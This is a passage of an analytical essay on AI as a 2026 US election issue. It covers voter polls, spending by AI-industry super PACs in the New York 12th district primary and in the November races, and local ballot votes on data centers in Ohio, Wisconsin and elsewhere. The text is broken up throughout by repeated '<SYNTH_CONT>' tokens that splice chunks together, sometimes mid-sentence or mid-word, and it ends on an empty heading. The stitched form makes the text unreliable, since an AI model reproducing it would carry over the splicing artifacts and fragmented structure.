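The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), also gives the second row good support. About 1 in 4 voters in that poll called AI data centers crucial. AI seems to have mattered a good deal to perhaps a quarter of voters and to have been the top issue for very few.

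Ranking AI as a top issue also doesn't show which of its effects a voter is worried about. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, so most of the 6% who ranked AI that highly did not think extinction likely. They were presumably thinking of more immediate concerns, such as work or electricity.

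None of these questions measures how many people would have voted differently if a candidate had taken the other side on AI, which is what candidates most want to know. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. In its exit poll, most self-identified Republicans said they opposed a new data center in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Some of those candidates may have opposed data centers too, but party clearly mattered more than data centers to most of these voters.

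Interested parties can therefore pick the number they like. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Lori Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman sponsoring an AI safety bill, combines the exit polls with local votes on data centers and concludes that "candidates who promised rules on AI won". She calls this obvious, but Democrats won widely in an election that was mostly about prices and an unpopular president, and they would probably have won widely with no AI policy at all. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the issue because of Cygnal's 1%. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

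### Why weakly held opinion attracts rivals

On an old issue such as abortion, most voters know which side they are on and which party agrees with them, so another advertisement changes little. On AI, most people have taken a side, but few use it to choose between candidates. If one in ten people on each side of AP-NORC's question started voting on the issue, candidates who favor caution could appeal to about 6% of the public, and candidates who want AI to go faster could appeal to less than 1%. Many of those voters would already support the candidate who agrees with them on AI, so the actual gain would be smaller, but it could still decide a close race.

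The popular side should therefore try to get the public to care more about AI, and Anthropic said its July donation was partly for this purpose. Events have helped to some extent. Boudreau found that the share of Americans naming AI as a policy priority had more than doubled since December, although AI still ranked far behind the cost of living and jobs.

It is usually easier to tie AI to issues people already vote on. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses as AI improves. Jobs may become more important. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night and taking his job.

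However, linking AI to electricity bills changes what would satisfy the public. A company could calm people who are angry about electricity prices by paying for its own power, without accepting any outside testing of its models. That might satisfy the AI populists, but Public First would have helped to rouse the public without getting the testing it wants. Ordinary people would still have won a concession, possibly one they value more than safety testing.

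Leading the Future has the unpopular position, so it has good reason to leave AI out of its ads. The industry also benefits if politicians believe that voters don't care. In TrueDot's survey, 3% of respondents named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, which ranked data centers 14th out of 15 issues. This agrees with NBC's October figure and is probably about right. But politicians who hear only that number will underestimate how many people object, which benefits OpenAI.

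### How firm are these opinions?

The best test would be to give people the strongest arguments from both sides and then ask them again. Polls from this period do this only partially. Politico's comes closest, because it tested one argument against data centers. At first, 37% of people supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed it. When the question added that their energy bill would rise by $5 a month, support fell by more than a third, to 23%. At $50 a month, it fell to 12%. Politico's figures don't show how many opponents would have supported the data center if the question had offered them $5 off their bill.

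Arguments in favor seem to do worse, though the evidence is thin, since it comes from one pollster's recollection of small focus groups. Buchanan told the Newsweek webinar that people in these groups called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Telling some participants that data centers help run services such as GPS navigation and Netflix did little to persuade them. They replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centers should be built. That reply is sensible, and the industry will need a better argument.

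Public opinion on AI's pace has been fairly steady. In five polls between January and September 2026, the share who thought AI was moving too fast stayed between about 60% and 71%, even as the industry's committees and their opponents spent tens of millions of dollars. Few of the ads were about AI, so the steadiness reflects how little anyone tried to change people's minds more than how hard it would be.

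Party loyalty may influence opinion on AI more than any argument does. In a YouGov poll from late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, the gap was 22 points. Around that time, leaders of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and Trump was arguing against one because of China. The two polls used different samples and questions, so the gap may not have grown this much. If it did, many Republicans may be taking their view of AI from Trump, and an AI company could then win them over by persuading him, without offering them anything.

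## What did AI campaign money buy in the 2026 elections?

The two big networks fought each other hardest in New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan. Alex Bores, an author of the state's RAISE Act, ran in the June 23, 2026, Democratic primary to replace Representative Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future spent heavily to stop Bores, and Public First spent even more to help him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator who had co-sponsored the same law.

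### The New York primary

By February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By early June, spending had reached $4.2 million against him and $5.5 million for him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. By primary day, AI super PACs had spent about $27 million on the race, nearly two-thirds of it in the last few weeks.

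Published totals for the race differ because they cover different committees. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two main networks. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts that network's share at $8.2 million, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Stan gives Public First about $15 million, perhaps because of late filings or spending by allies. The $27 million total comes from Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, which includes every AI committee that supported Bores, such as Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back, and puts their combined spending at $19 million. On any of these counts, Bores's AI supporters outspent his AI opponents by at least three to two.

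Leading the Future's early advertising mentioned AI law, but a later ad attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a controversial data company. City & State (2026) reported in January that the network's Democratic arm had spent $326,000 on this ad, and that Bores had sent a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of making false statements. The network kept running the ad. The Texas Tribune points out that the network's own backers include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, so the network presumably had no objection to the company but expected Manhattan Democrats to have one.

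Bores's campaign presented the attacks as a reason to support him. A spokesperson said that "the worst people in America" were spending $10 million against him. But by early June, Bores had also received $186,000 from employees of Anthropic, $73,800 from employees of Google and $57,500 from employees of OpenAI. According to Particle.news' *AI Money Floods NY‑12 Primary*, his rivals pressed him about industry backing in a televised debate and argued that his AI proposals would favor tech firms.

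His defeat has ordinary explanations. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In February, City & State found that Lasher drew a larger share of his donations from the district than any of the other three campaigns it examined. Lasher won with 39% of the vote.

The result is weak evidence of what voters wanted on AI, because Lasher and Bores wanted much the same things. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

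It is also unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* adds that the network declined to celebrate his loss. However, Calvin is an ally of Bores, and Bores's supporters were also spending up to $19 million to make him known. The polls are also consistent with the attacks reducing his support, as intended, while his supporters' spending raised it by more until the end of the race.

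Neither network got the result it wanted. Leading the Future defeated its target, but the winner also supports AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work on public policy at Google, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it elected a vocal champion of AI rules. Public First spent most of its Democratic money on this attempt. Transformer counts $18.5 million of campaign spending by its Democratic arm over the election cycle, and if Public First's share was $13 million, about 70% of that total went to Bores.

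In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White called the spending "a real experiment" in whether such money could sway races. The early signs were bad for its other purpose, warning politicians away from strict AI rules. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won a Utah state Senate race after months of criticizing AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill, but he said he would continue working on AI policy in the Senate. Leading the Future also followed through on that warning only once. Citation Needed's breakdown of the group's $37.3 million shows that it spent $8.2 million against candidates, essentially all of it against Bores.

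### Ads about other things

The Palantir ad was typical in avoiding AI policy. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* describes the two networks' ads in the first primaries of the year as "about everything except AI". Political Bytes (2026) describes ads on immigration and health care in Texas, North Carolina and New York. The ad for Chris Gober in Texas came close to the subject, praising his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but did not mention AI.

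Leading the Future's silence about AI is easy to understand, since most people disagree with its position. Public First's silence is more surprising because its position is popular, but the likely reason is that voters care more about other issues. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance faster than any other. An ad buyer with a few weeks to elect someone will choose a subject that already influences votes. Building concern about AI takes longer and helps every candidate who shares Public First's position, including Lasher.

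Elite factions can therefore fight expensive election campaigns over AI without competing for public support on AI, which is a problem for the rivalry argument. Still, if Leading the Future had thought it could win an open argument about AI regulation, it would presumably have tried to have one somewhere.

### Wins and losses in the primaries

Advertising is more likely to sway voters in a primary than in a general election, because the candidates all belong to the same party and many are unknown. The AI industry's claims of success rely mainly on primaries, and the evidence supports some of them.

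The first contests, in March, went well for Leading the Future. American Mission spent about $372,000 on advertising for Gober, who won his nomination. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) called Public First's results that night mixed. The network had spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina, who led by just over 1,000 votes with a recount to come. The race was so close that the spending could easily have decided it, but so could many other factors. Three candidates the network supported in Texas went to runoffs.

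Two weeks later, in Illinois, the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often", according to Fortune (2026). But Leading the Future spent over $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, a former congresswoman who won the primary for an open seat. Common Dreams reports that crypto and pro-Israel groups also helped her.

By April the network was describing a string of primary wins to Fox News and promising $1.5 million for three more Republicans: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. All three were running in districts that Fox News called reliably Republican, so the primary winners could expect to go to Congress. Spending on such primaries is sensible, but it is hard to know how much credit the network deserves, because Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan, which helps a great deal in a Republican primary. Flint lost in November, so Montana's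 1st district was less reliably Republican than it had looked.

### The November results

Leading the Future spent cautiously in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of figures from The Intercept. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

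The table lists the November results that Gage and White single out. It leaves out Leading the Future's many winners in safe seats and includes candidates whom a network helped only in the primary.

| Who supported them | Won in November | Lost in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | None listed |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | None listed | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), Jay Feely (Arizona) |
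| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None listed |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida), Alex Mealer (Texas) |
| Alliance for a Better Future, Republicans | None listed | Susan Collins (Maine), Mike Rogers (Michigan), Ashley Hinson (Iowa), Roger Marshall (Kansas), all for the Senate |

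The most expensive loss was in South Carolina. Senator Lindsey Graham won the Republican primary in June, with $305,000 in support from American Mission, and then died. According to AdImpact, the governor appointed Graham's sister, Darline, to the seat at Trump's urging, and she ran for a full term. Leading the Future's committees spent $5.2 million supporting her through a primary runoff and the general election, according to a later count by Citation Needed that is somewhat higher than the estimates from election week. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

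Graham's loss is unusually weak evidence of how voters judged AI money, even though the nickname was about AI and the Democrat won in a Republican state. She had never planned on a life in politics before her brother's death, according to *Darline Graham promotes Trump's agenda in her political debut* (Kinnard, 2026), and she ran on Trump's priorities in a terrible year for his party.

Public First had tried to build support in both parties, but while the network's Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* puts that arm's spending at $7.9 million. The network's best result was probably in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Rutinel. You Can Push Back had already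 put $977,000 into Rutinel's primary. Wiener's victory matters more for policy because it gives Congress an author of AI safety legislation even though Bores lost. As a California state senator, Wiener wrote SB 1047, a pioneering AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

Ricketts, the Republican exception, is weak evidence of Public First's influence because the group spent its $263,000 on his primary. In the general election, Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques win his primary in a district redrawn to favor Republicans, but White reports that the Democrat, Shomari Figures, won the general election.

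### How many close races did Leading the Future lose?

Postelection accounts disagree about how to count Buckhout's race. Gage writes that the network picked three competitive general election races, Graham's, Flint's and Buckhout's, and lost all of them. White lists Buckhout's race as a mixed result because the network's $509,000 went to her primary, which she won.

Feely also belongs on the list if help in a primary counts. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows that American Mission reported spending about $616,000 for his primary in June, and he lost in November. Gage also credits the network with one win outside its safe seats, Moskowitz's, which doesn't quite fit the claim that it lost every competitive race it entered.

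At least five candidates whom Leading the Future helped at some stage ended up in competitive general elections, and four of them lost. Counting only money spent in the general election would remove Buckhout and Feely and leave at most two losses and one win. Both counts are too small to support firm conclusions about the network's skill or how voters responded to its ads, but they do show that it took few risks in November.

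### What a win rate hides

After the election, a spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

That makes 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%. (White's totals differ slightly from Fairshake's.) If Fairshake's advertising had changed no votes, its 74 favorites would still have won. If the competitive races were coin flips, it would have won about nine of those too. Its record would then have been about 83 of 92, or 90%, which is one win fewer than it actually had.

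Fairshake could also have improved its win rate without influencing anybody. If it had sent small sums to another 74 favorites and they had all won, its record would have been 158 of 166, or 95%. The crypto industry's committees seem to have done something like this. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), White notes that 26 seats drew almost identical amounts, about $150,000 each.

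Fairshake's results look very different when measured by dollars instead of races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported the losing side. Its largest loss by far was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won.

Fairshake's 92% win rate is not evidence of influence, but that doesn't prove its money was wasted. Its candidates in the 18 competitive races may have started as underdogs, in which case winning 10 would be impressive. To judge that, we would need to know each candidate's chances before Fairshake spent money on the race.

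The same caution applies to Leading the Future, which spread its money over 50 races and won mainly in safe seats. Kovacevich points out that AI committees usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. Most of the candidates the network helped will be in Congress, and most of those would have won without its help.

Critics of the industry can also mislead with totals. White found that crypto and AI committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by the morning after the election, and $28.3 million on the winning side. But $64 million of the losing money was crypto's spending in Ohio, so the total mostly reflects crypto's loss there and is poor evidence about AI money.

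### AI money or the Democratic wave?

The AI populists had the most impressive record of all. According to Gage, all six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's in the general election. The usual figure of 11 defeated targets counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice, because both groups opposed him. So they had ten separate targets:

- Tomorrow Together opposed Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan.
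- Guardrails Alliance opposed Husted, Flint, Feely, Buckhout and Jimmy Gomez.

Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Only six of the populists' targets were Republicans running for Republican-held House seats, so most of the Democratic gains came in places where these two groups had no target. A perfect record also isn't very surprising in such a year. If each of the nine Republicans had an 80% chance of losing, and the results were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. The true chance would be higher, because in a wave the same national mood affects every seat and the results are far from independent.

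Party also explains the results of the two big networks better than AI policy does. Leading the Future and Public First supported 14 of the candidates in the table. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 13 of them. The exception was Ricketts, a Republican who beat an independent. Predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right for nine. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks supported opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. The 14 are not a random sample, but the way they were selected is unlikely to explain a pattern this strong.

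Gomez is the only one of the populists' targets whose result the wave doesn't explain, because he is a Democrat. His defeat in Los Angeles is therefore the best evidence that the populists' campaign can hurt a candidate, but it is only one race, and an incumbent can lose for many reasons.

A better test would compare the populists' targets with Republicans in similar seats whom nobody attacked over AI, because the targets' losses alone don't show whether the campaign worked. If the targets did worse by a few points, it probably did.

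### Turning AI money into a liability

Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic", which would reverse the Fairshake plan. If accepting an AI committee's help loses a candidate more votes than the committee's ads win, candidates will start refusing the help, and a large fund will be of little use.

The clearest attempt to use a candidate's AI backing against her was in North Carolina's 1st district. Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Buckhout win her primary in the spring, and Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the fall general election. One ad in the race attacked her for her AI super PAC support, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). The Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept his seat.

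Democratic campaigns and their allies did something similar on a much larger scale. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules for technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding the industry accountable. It found only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. It estimates that the newer ads cost about $60 million. Their most common themes were the cost of living and pay-to-play corruption in Washington. Others warned about AI, called for pauses on data centers or accused companies of using AI to deny health coverage.

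The group wants Democrats to believe that this message works. Its count also covers ads about the whole technology industry, so not all of the $60 million went to ads about AI. Its best argument is that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. If more than 130 campaigns independently decided to attack the industry, they probably had polling that supported the decision. That is decent evidence that the message was useful to Democrats in 2026, but not that it decided many races, because any Democratic message would have looked good that year.

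These ads come closer to supporting the rivalry argument than the super PACs' ads about immigration do. Candidates sought votes by promising to restrain an industry, and voters who responded were at least responding to that promise. But many of the ads attacked the industry's money and its allies in Washington, which commits a candidate to very little. A new member of Congress who won by denouncing an opponent's AI donors can act consistently with that message by refusing their money, without doing anything to restrain the industry.

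Attacks on AI money can also hurt more than one side. In New York, rivals attacked Bores for his AI support, although it came from people who wanted stricter rules, and Lasher drew no distinction between the two companies in his speech. If voters come to distrust all AI money, Public First will suffer along with Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance may suffer too, because some of its money comes from AI industry employees.

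Attacking the industry did not guarantee victory either. In a Utah congressional primary, the challenger Karianne Lisonbee made Representative Blake Moore's position on a huge proposed data center a central issue. Moore argued that data centers matter for national security and that local communities should have a say over water, and he won. Axios concluded in July, before the general election campaign, that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone, and the November results don't clearly contradict that.

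### The donors pull back

Before the November elections, Greg and Anna Brockman backed out of the second half of the $50 million that Leading the Future had said they would give. In February, the group told The New York Times that the remaining $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff in an internal message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the decision became public only at the end of September.

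Brockman explained why in his message, writing that he felt terrible that the super PAC kept "reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction for people there. OpenAI employees had criticized the donation as an attempt by company leaders to block regulation. Ten days before the message, OpenAI had said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Some of the company's staff pledged in July to give Guardrails Alliance a combined total of more than $200,000. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's reversal.

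A powerful donor backed down here, which is the third of the four signs of popular leverage. But the displeasure he mentioned was that of OpenAI's employees, whose work the company needs and who could leave for a competitor. Public hostility to the super PAC probably made them more uncomfortable, so the wider public may have played an indirect part. Still, this looks more like the old leverage of workers, which full automation would remove, than a new kind that comes from rivalry. The only direct benefit to the public was $25 million less advertising.

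Sam Altman went further in October, saying, in Stan's paraphrase, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presented this as a confession of failure. Altman spoke a month before the election, so he was judging the primaries and the industry's reputation. He also had a reason to say it, because OpenAI had spent months trying to distance itself from its president's super PAC.

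Some critics explain Leading the Future's caution in contested races similarly. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That is plausible, and if he is right, public hostility limited what the industry could do. But an industry that wants allies in both parties also has good reason to stay out of races that might decide which party controls Congress, whatever the public thinks of data centers. Neither explanation fits the late spending in South Carolina well, unless the network assumed that a Republican was sure to win there.

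Both networks plan to continue. Leading the Future said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show "who actually cares". Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, had said after the New York primary that it would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". That sounds friendlier than warning about a patchwork of state rules, but the goal hasn't changed. Brad Carson said, "We showed our might", and Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

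Carson's claim is generous to a network that spent most of its Democratic money on a candidate who lost. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". That may be its more lasting effect, and a good part of the money came from Leading the Future. Leading the Future will probably need Andreessen and Horowitz even more in 2028, since the Brockmans supplied a third of its money this time.

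## Why did voters oppose data centers almost everywhere they were asked?

On the day of the November 2026 congressional elections, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers. The side that wanted fewer data centers won 40 of them. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports this count, which comes from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. These votes are better evidence of what people wanted than the races the super PACs fought over, because people voted on a specific rule instead of a candidate with a party label.

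### Bans, pauses and conditions

Voters approved 27 measures that limited or objected to data centers and defeated 13 that would have made building them easier (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). The 27 included five outright bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoriums in Maine and two advisory statements in Illinois. The rest set conditions, such as zoning rules or a public vote on any project above a certain size.

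More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where 18 communities voted on 21 of them. The state already had more than 200 working data centers and 125 local moratoriums, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reports that nine communities passed measures that used a proposed state constitutional amendment as a model. The amendment would ban data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, which would still allow small ones but block the largest AI projects. One developer's plan for Janesville, Wisconsin, called for 800 megawatts.

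Most of the results were lopsided. In each of four Illinois townships, at least 74% of voters opposed data centers (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). The vote in Janesville was closer (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*).

| Place | What the measure would do | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhambra, California | Ban data centers | About 82% yes | Williams |
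| Edgewater, Florida | Ban new and expanded data centers | About 77% yes | Williams |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centers | About two-thirds yes | The Highland County Press |
| Perry, Ohio | Require financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | Over 87% yes | Rogelberg |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Rezone four sites for a data center | About 80% no | Rogelberg |
| Joliet, Illinois | Advise the city council to approve data centers | Nearly 80% no | Miller |
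| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require a public vote on projects over $450 million at a former car plant | 63% yes | Schulz |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require extra review of large projects | 76% no | Greenwood |

Other American communities might not reject data centers as often as these 40 out of 41 did, because measures usually reach the ballot where residents are already angry enough to collect signatures, often about a nearby project. But the margins were wide. If 80% of voters oppose data centers in a town where residents organized, opposition in a typical town could be 25 points lower and still be a majority.

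National polls also show opposition, though less consistently. Gallup found in May that about 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their local area. Politico's poll found much less opposition before it mentioned electricity bills, but about a third of its respondents took neither side. A ballot measure offers only yes or no, and voters have usually heard about the electricity bills by the time they vote.

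### The exception in North Dakota

Harwood's voters rejected, by 325 votes to 105, a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project of any kind. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure, saying that it could have affected other businesses and would have been a financial burden for such a small city. A voter could easily have agreed with him and still disliked the data center, so some headlines went too far in describing the result as a vote for data centers.

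*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that supporters of the measure blamed a campaign against it. Business groups also organized against Janesville's measure, which passed by a smaller margin than most of the others. Two towns are a small sample, but they suggest that some of the huge margins elsewhere may reflect how rarely anyone argued against those measures.

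### From petition to law in Trenton

Trenton, a small city in southwestern Ohio, shows how much work a ballot measure can take. Residents had spent months objecting to a 250-megawatt data center on 141 acres of former farmland. In July 2026 they petitioned to add a ban on building data centers to the city's charter, roughly its constitution. Barry Blankenship, one of their leaders, said they needed 128 signatures and had collected more than 450, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). The county board of elections found 336 valid.

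The city council refused to put the ban on the ballot anyway. The dispute was apparently over whether the petition needed signatures equal to a tenth of the people who had voted in the last city election or a tenth of registered voters. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* reports that 1,277 people had voted and 8,197 were registered. The petition easily passed the 128 signatures required by the first method but fell far short of the 820 required by the second. WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026) reports that the county prosecutor's office favored counting those who had voted, but said that the city had the final say.

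The Ohio Supreme Court disagreed about who had the final say and ordered the city to hold a vote. At the next council meeting, a representative of the prosecutor delivered a letter explaining that the ban could still go on the November ballot and warning the council to consider the consequences of ignoring the court. The council then put the ban on the ballot, according to WCPO's *Trenton passes data center ban to November ballot for voters to decide* (2026). The ban passed with 80% of the vote.

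Because the ban is in Trenton's charter, the council cannot repeal it by an ordinary vote. But Blankenship had said from the start that it would not stop the data center that prompted it, which was already under construction. Organizers hope it will keep out a much larger Amazon campus of 18 buildings.

Voters in Ashville, another Ohio community, tried to block a campus that was already under construction. When the village's fiscal officer refused to send their petition to the board of elections, they too needed the Ohio Supreme Court, which ordered the village to send it, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*.

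### What residents objected to

Secrecy is the complaint with the clearest evidence. In Wrightstown, Wisconsin, 87% of voters opposed data centers in an advisory vote in August, after learning that local leaders had held early talks with a developer. Mike Swartz, who supported the Harwood measure, said residents there felt "blindsided" by how fast the project moved. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for openness about data centers, told Schulz that anger at being shut out helped the measures pass. Her group has an interest in that explanation, but the behavior of Trenton's council supports it.

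Land use is also easy to document. Harwood's council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for its project. WHIO reported that Wilmington, Ohio, had set aside nearly 1,000 acres for two data centers, one for Amazon and one for Ardent Technologies. The November vote appears to have overturned only the rezoning for Ardent. The Ohio townships of Monroe and Sprigg voted for zoning limits specifically to preserve farmland. Nobody disputes that the farmland would be lost, but whether it is worth more than a data center is a question of values.

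The effect on electricity bills depends on who pays for the new power plants and lines. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year to serve a data center and has a million other customers. If the data center pays $60 million, the other customers cover the remaining $40 million, or $40 each a year. If it pays $120 million, the extra $20 million could reduce their bills. When the terms of the deal are secret, residents can't tell whether their bills will rise or fall.

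Water use also varies, because some cooling systems need far more water than others. In January, Wilmington's planning commission postponed a vote on Amazon's $4 billion data center after city staff found details missing from the application, including some about water, according to WYSU's *Wilmington planning commission tables vote on $4B Amazon data center* (2026). The missing details gave residents a good reason to worry, though they don't show that the data center would have strained the water supply.

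Supporters of data centers mainly cite jobs and tax revenue, and Janesville is one of their better cases. General Motors ran a plant there until 2008, and the empty site needs about $30 million of environmental cleanup. A developer offered to buy the land, clean it up and build an $8 billion campus. PBS's *Janesville once a symbol of the Great Recession becomes AI data center* quotes Garrik Harwick, an electricians' union official, who wanted to see the site "add to the tax base and employ a bunch of people". The project would have created construction jobs, but most of them would have ended when the campus was finished. Tax revenue lasts longer, but a city collects less of it if it grants tax breaks to attract the project.

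None of these complaints alone fully explains majorities of 80%. A simpler explanation is that residents give up very little by voting no. The noise, traffic and lost farmland stay near the site, but people in a town that bans data centers can still use chatbots and other services that run elsewhere. Many of the people who voted for these bans probably use AI every day, so the results are much better evidence of opposition to living next to an enormous building than of opposition to AI.

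### What developers offered

A developer can offer more to residents who see little benefit in a data center, as one did in DeForest, a suburb of Madison, Wisconsin. *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026) reports that no developer had offered such wide-ranging community investments and protections before. DeForest turned the project down anyway. Local opposition therefore produced a better offer, as one would expect if residents had leverage, but the community still valued keeping the data center out more than what the developer offered.

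Residents also have to decide whether to believe a developer's offer. Perry, an Ohio village, now requires any developer who wants a local tax break to back its promises of tax revenue with a bond, which works much like an insurance policy. The measure also requires developers to meet noise limits to get the tax break. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Oracle is building a $15 billion campus, chose to require public approval for large tax incremental districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In these districts, a city pays for a project's roads and pipes and recovers the money from the extra property tax.

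Unlike these rules, a developer's own assurances usually aren't binding. The same is true of promises to pay for a data center's power, whether a company makes them alone or with the White House. Such a promise protects other customers only if regulators write it into electricity rates or someone has a contractual right to enforce it.

Officials' concessions can be just as weak. In Mason, Michigan, residents who considered a city ordinance regulating data centers inadequate collected 700 signatures for a vote on it. The council repealed the ordinance before the vote could be held. Mayor Russell Whipple pointed out that the council could pass it again at the next meeting, whereas a referendum would have suspended it for five months. The repeal gave residents what their petition asked for, but it also kept the decision with the council.

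### Politicians take notice

Voters punished local officials most harshly in Piqua, Ohio, where they banned data centers and, in a recall vote at the same election, removed the mayor, the vice mayor and a third member of the city commission because they had approved a data center for Meta a year earlier. Like Fairshake's attacks on members of Congress, the recall was a warning to others, here every local official in Ohio with a data center proposal to consider.

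Candidates for higher office were already using the issue. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his Senate campaign in Ohio and called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". This was a safe attack, since 71% of Ohioans polled in October favored a temporary ban on building data centers. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and some of the ads Tech Oversight counted in 136 races called for pauses on data centers.

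The Piqua recall is better evidence than either Senate race that data centers mattered to voters. Brown and Andrews won in a very good year for Democrats, while Piqua's voters removed officials over a specific decision.

### A veto over one site

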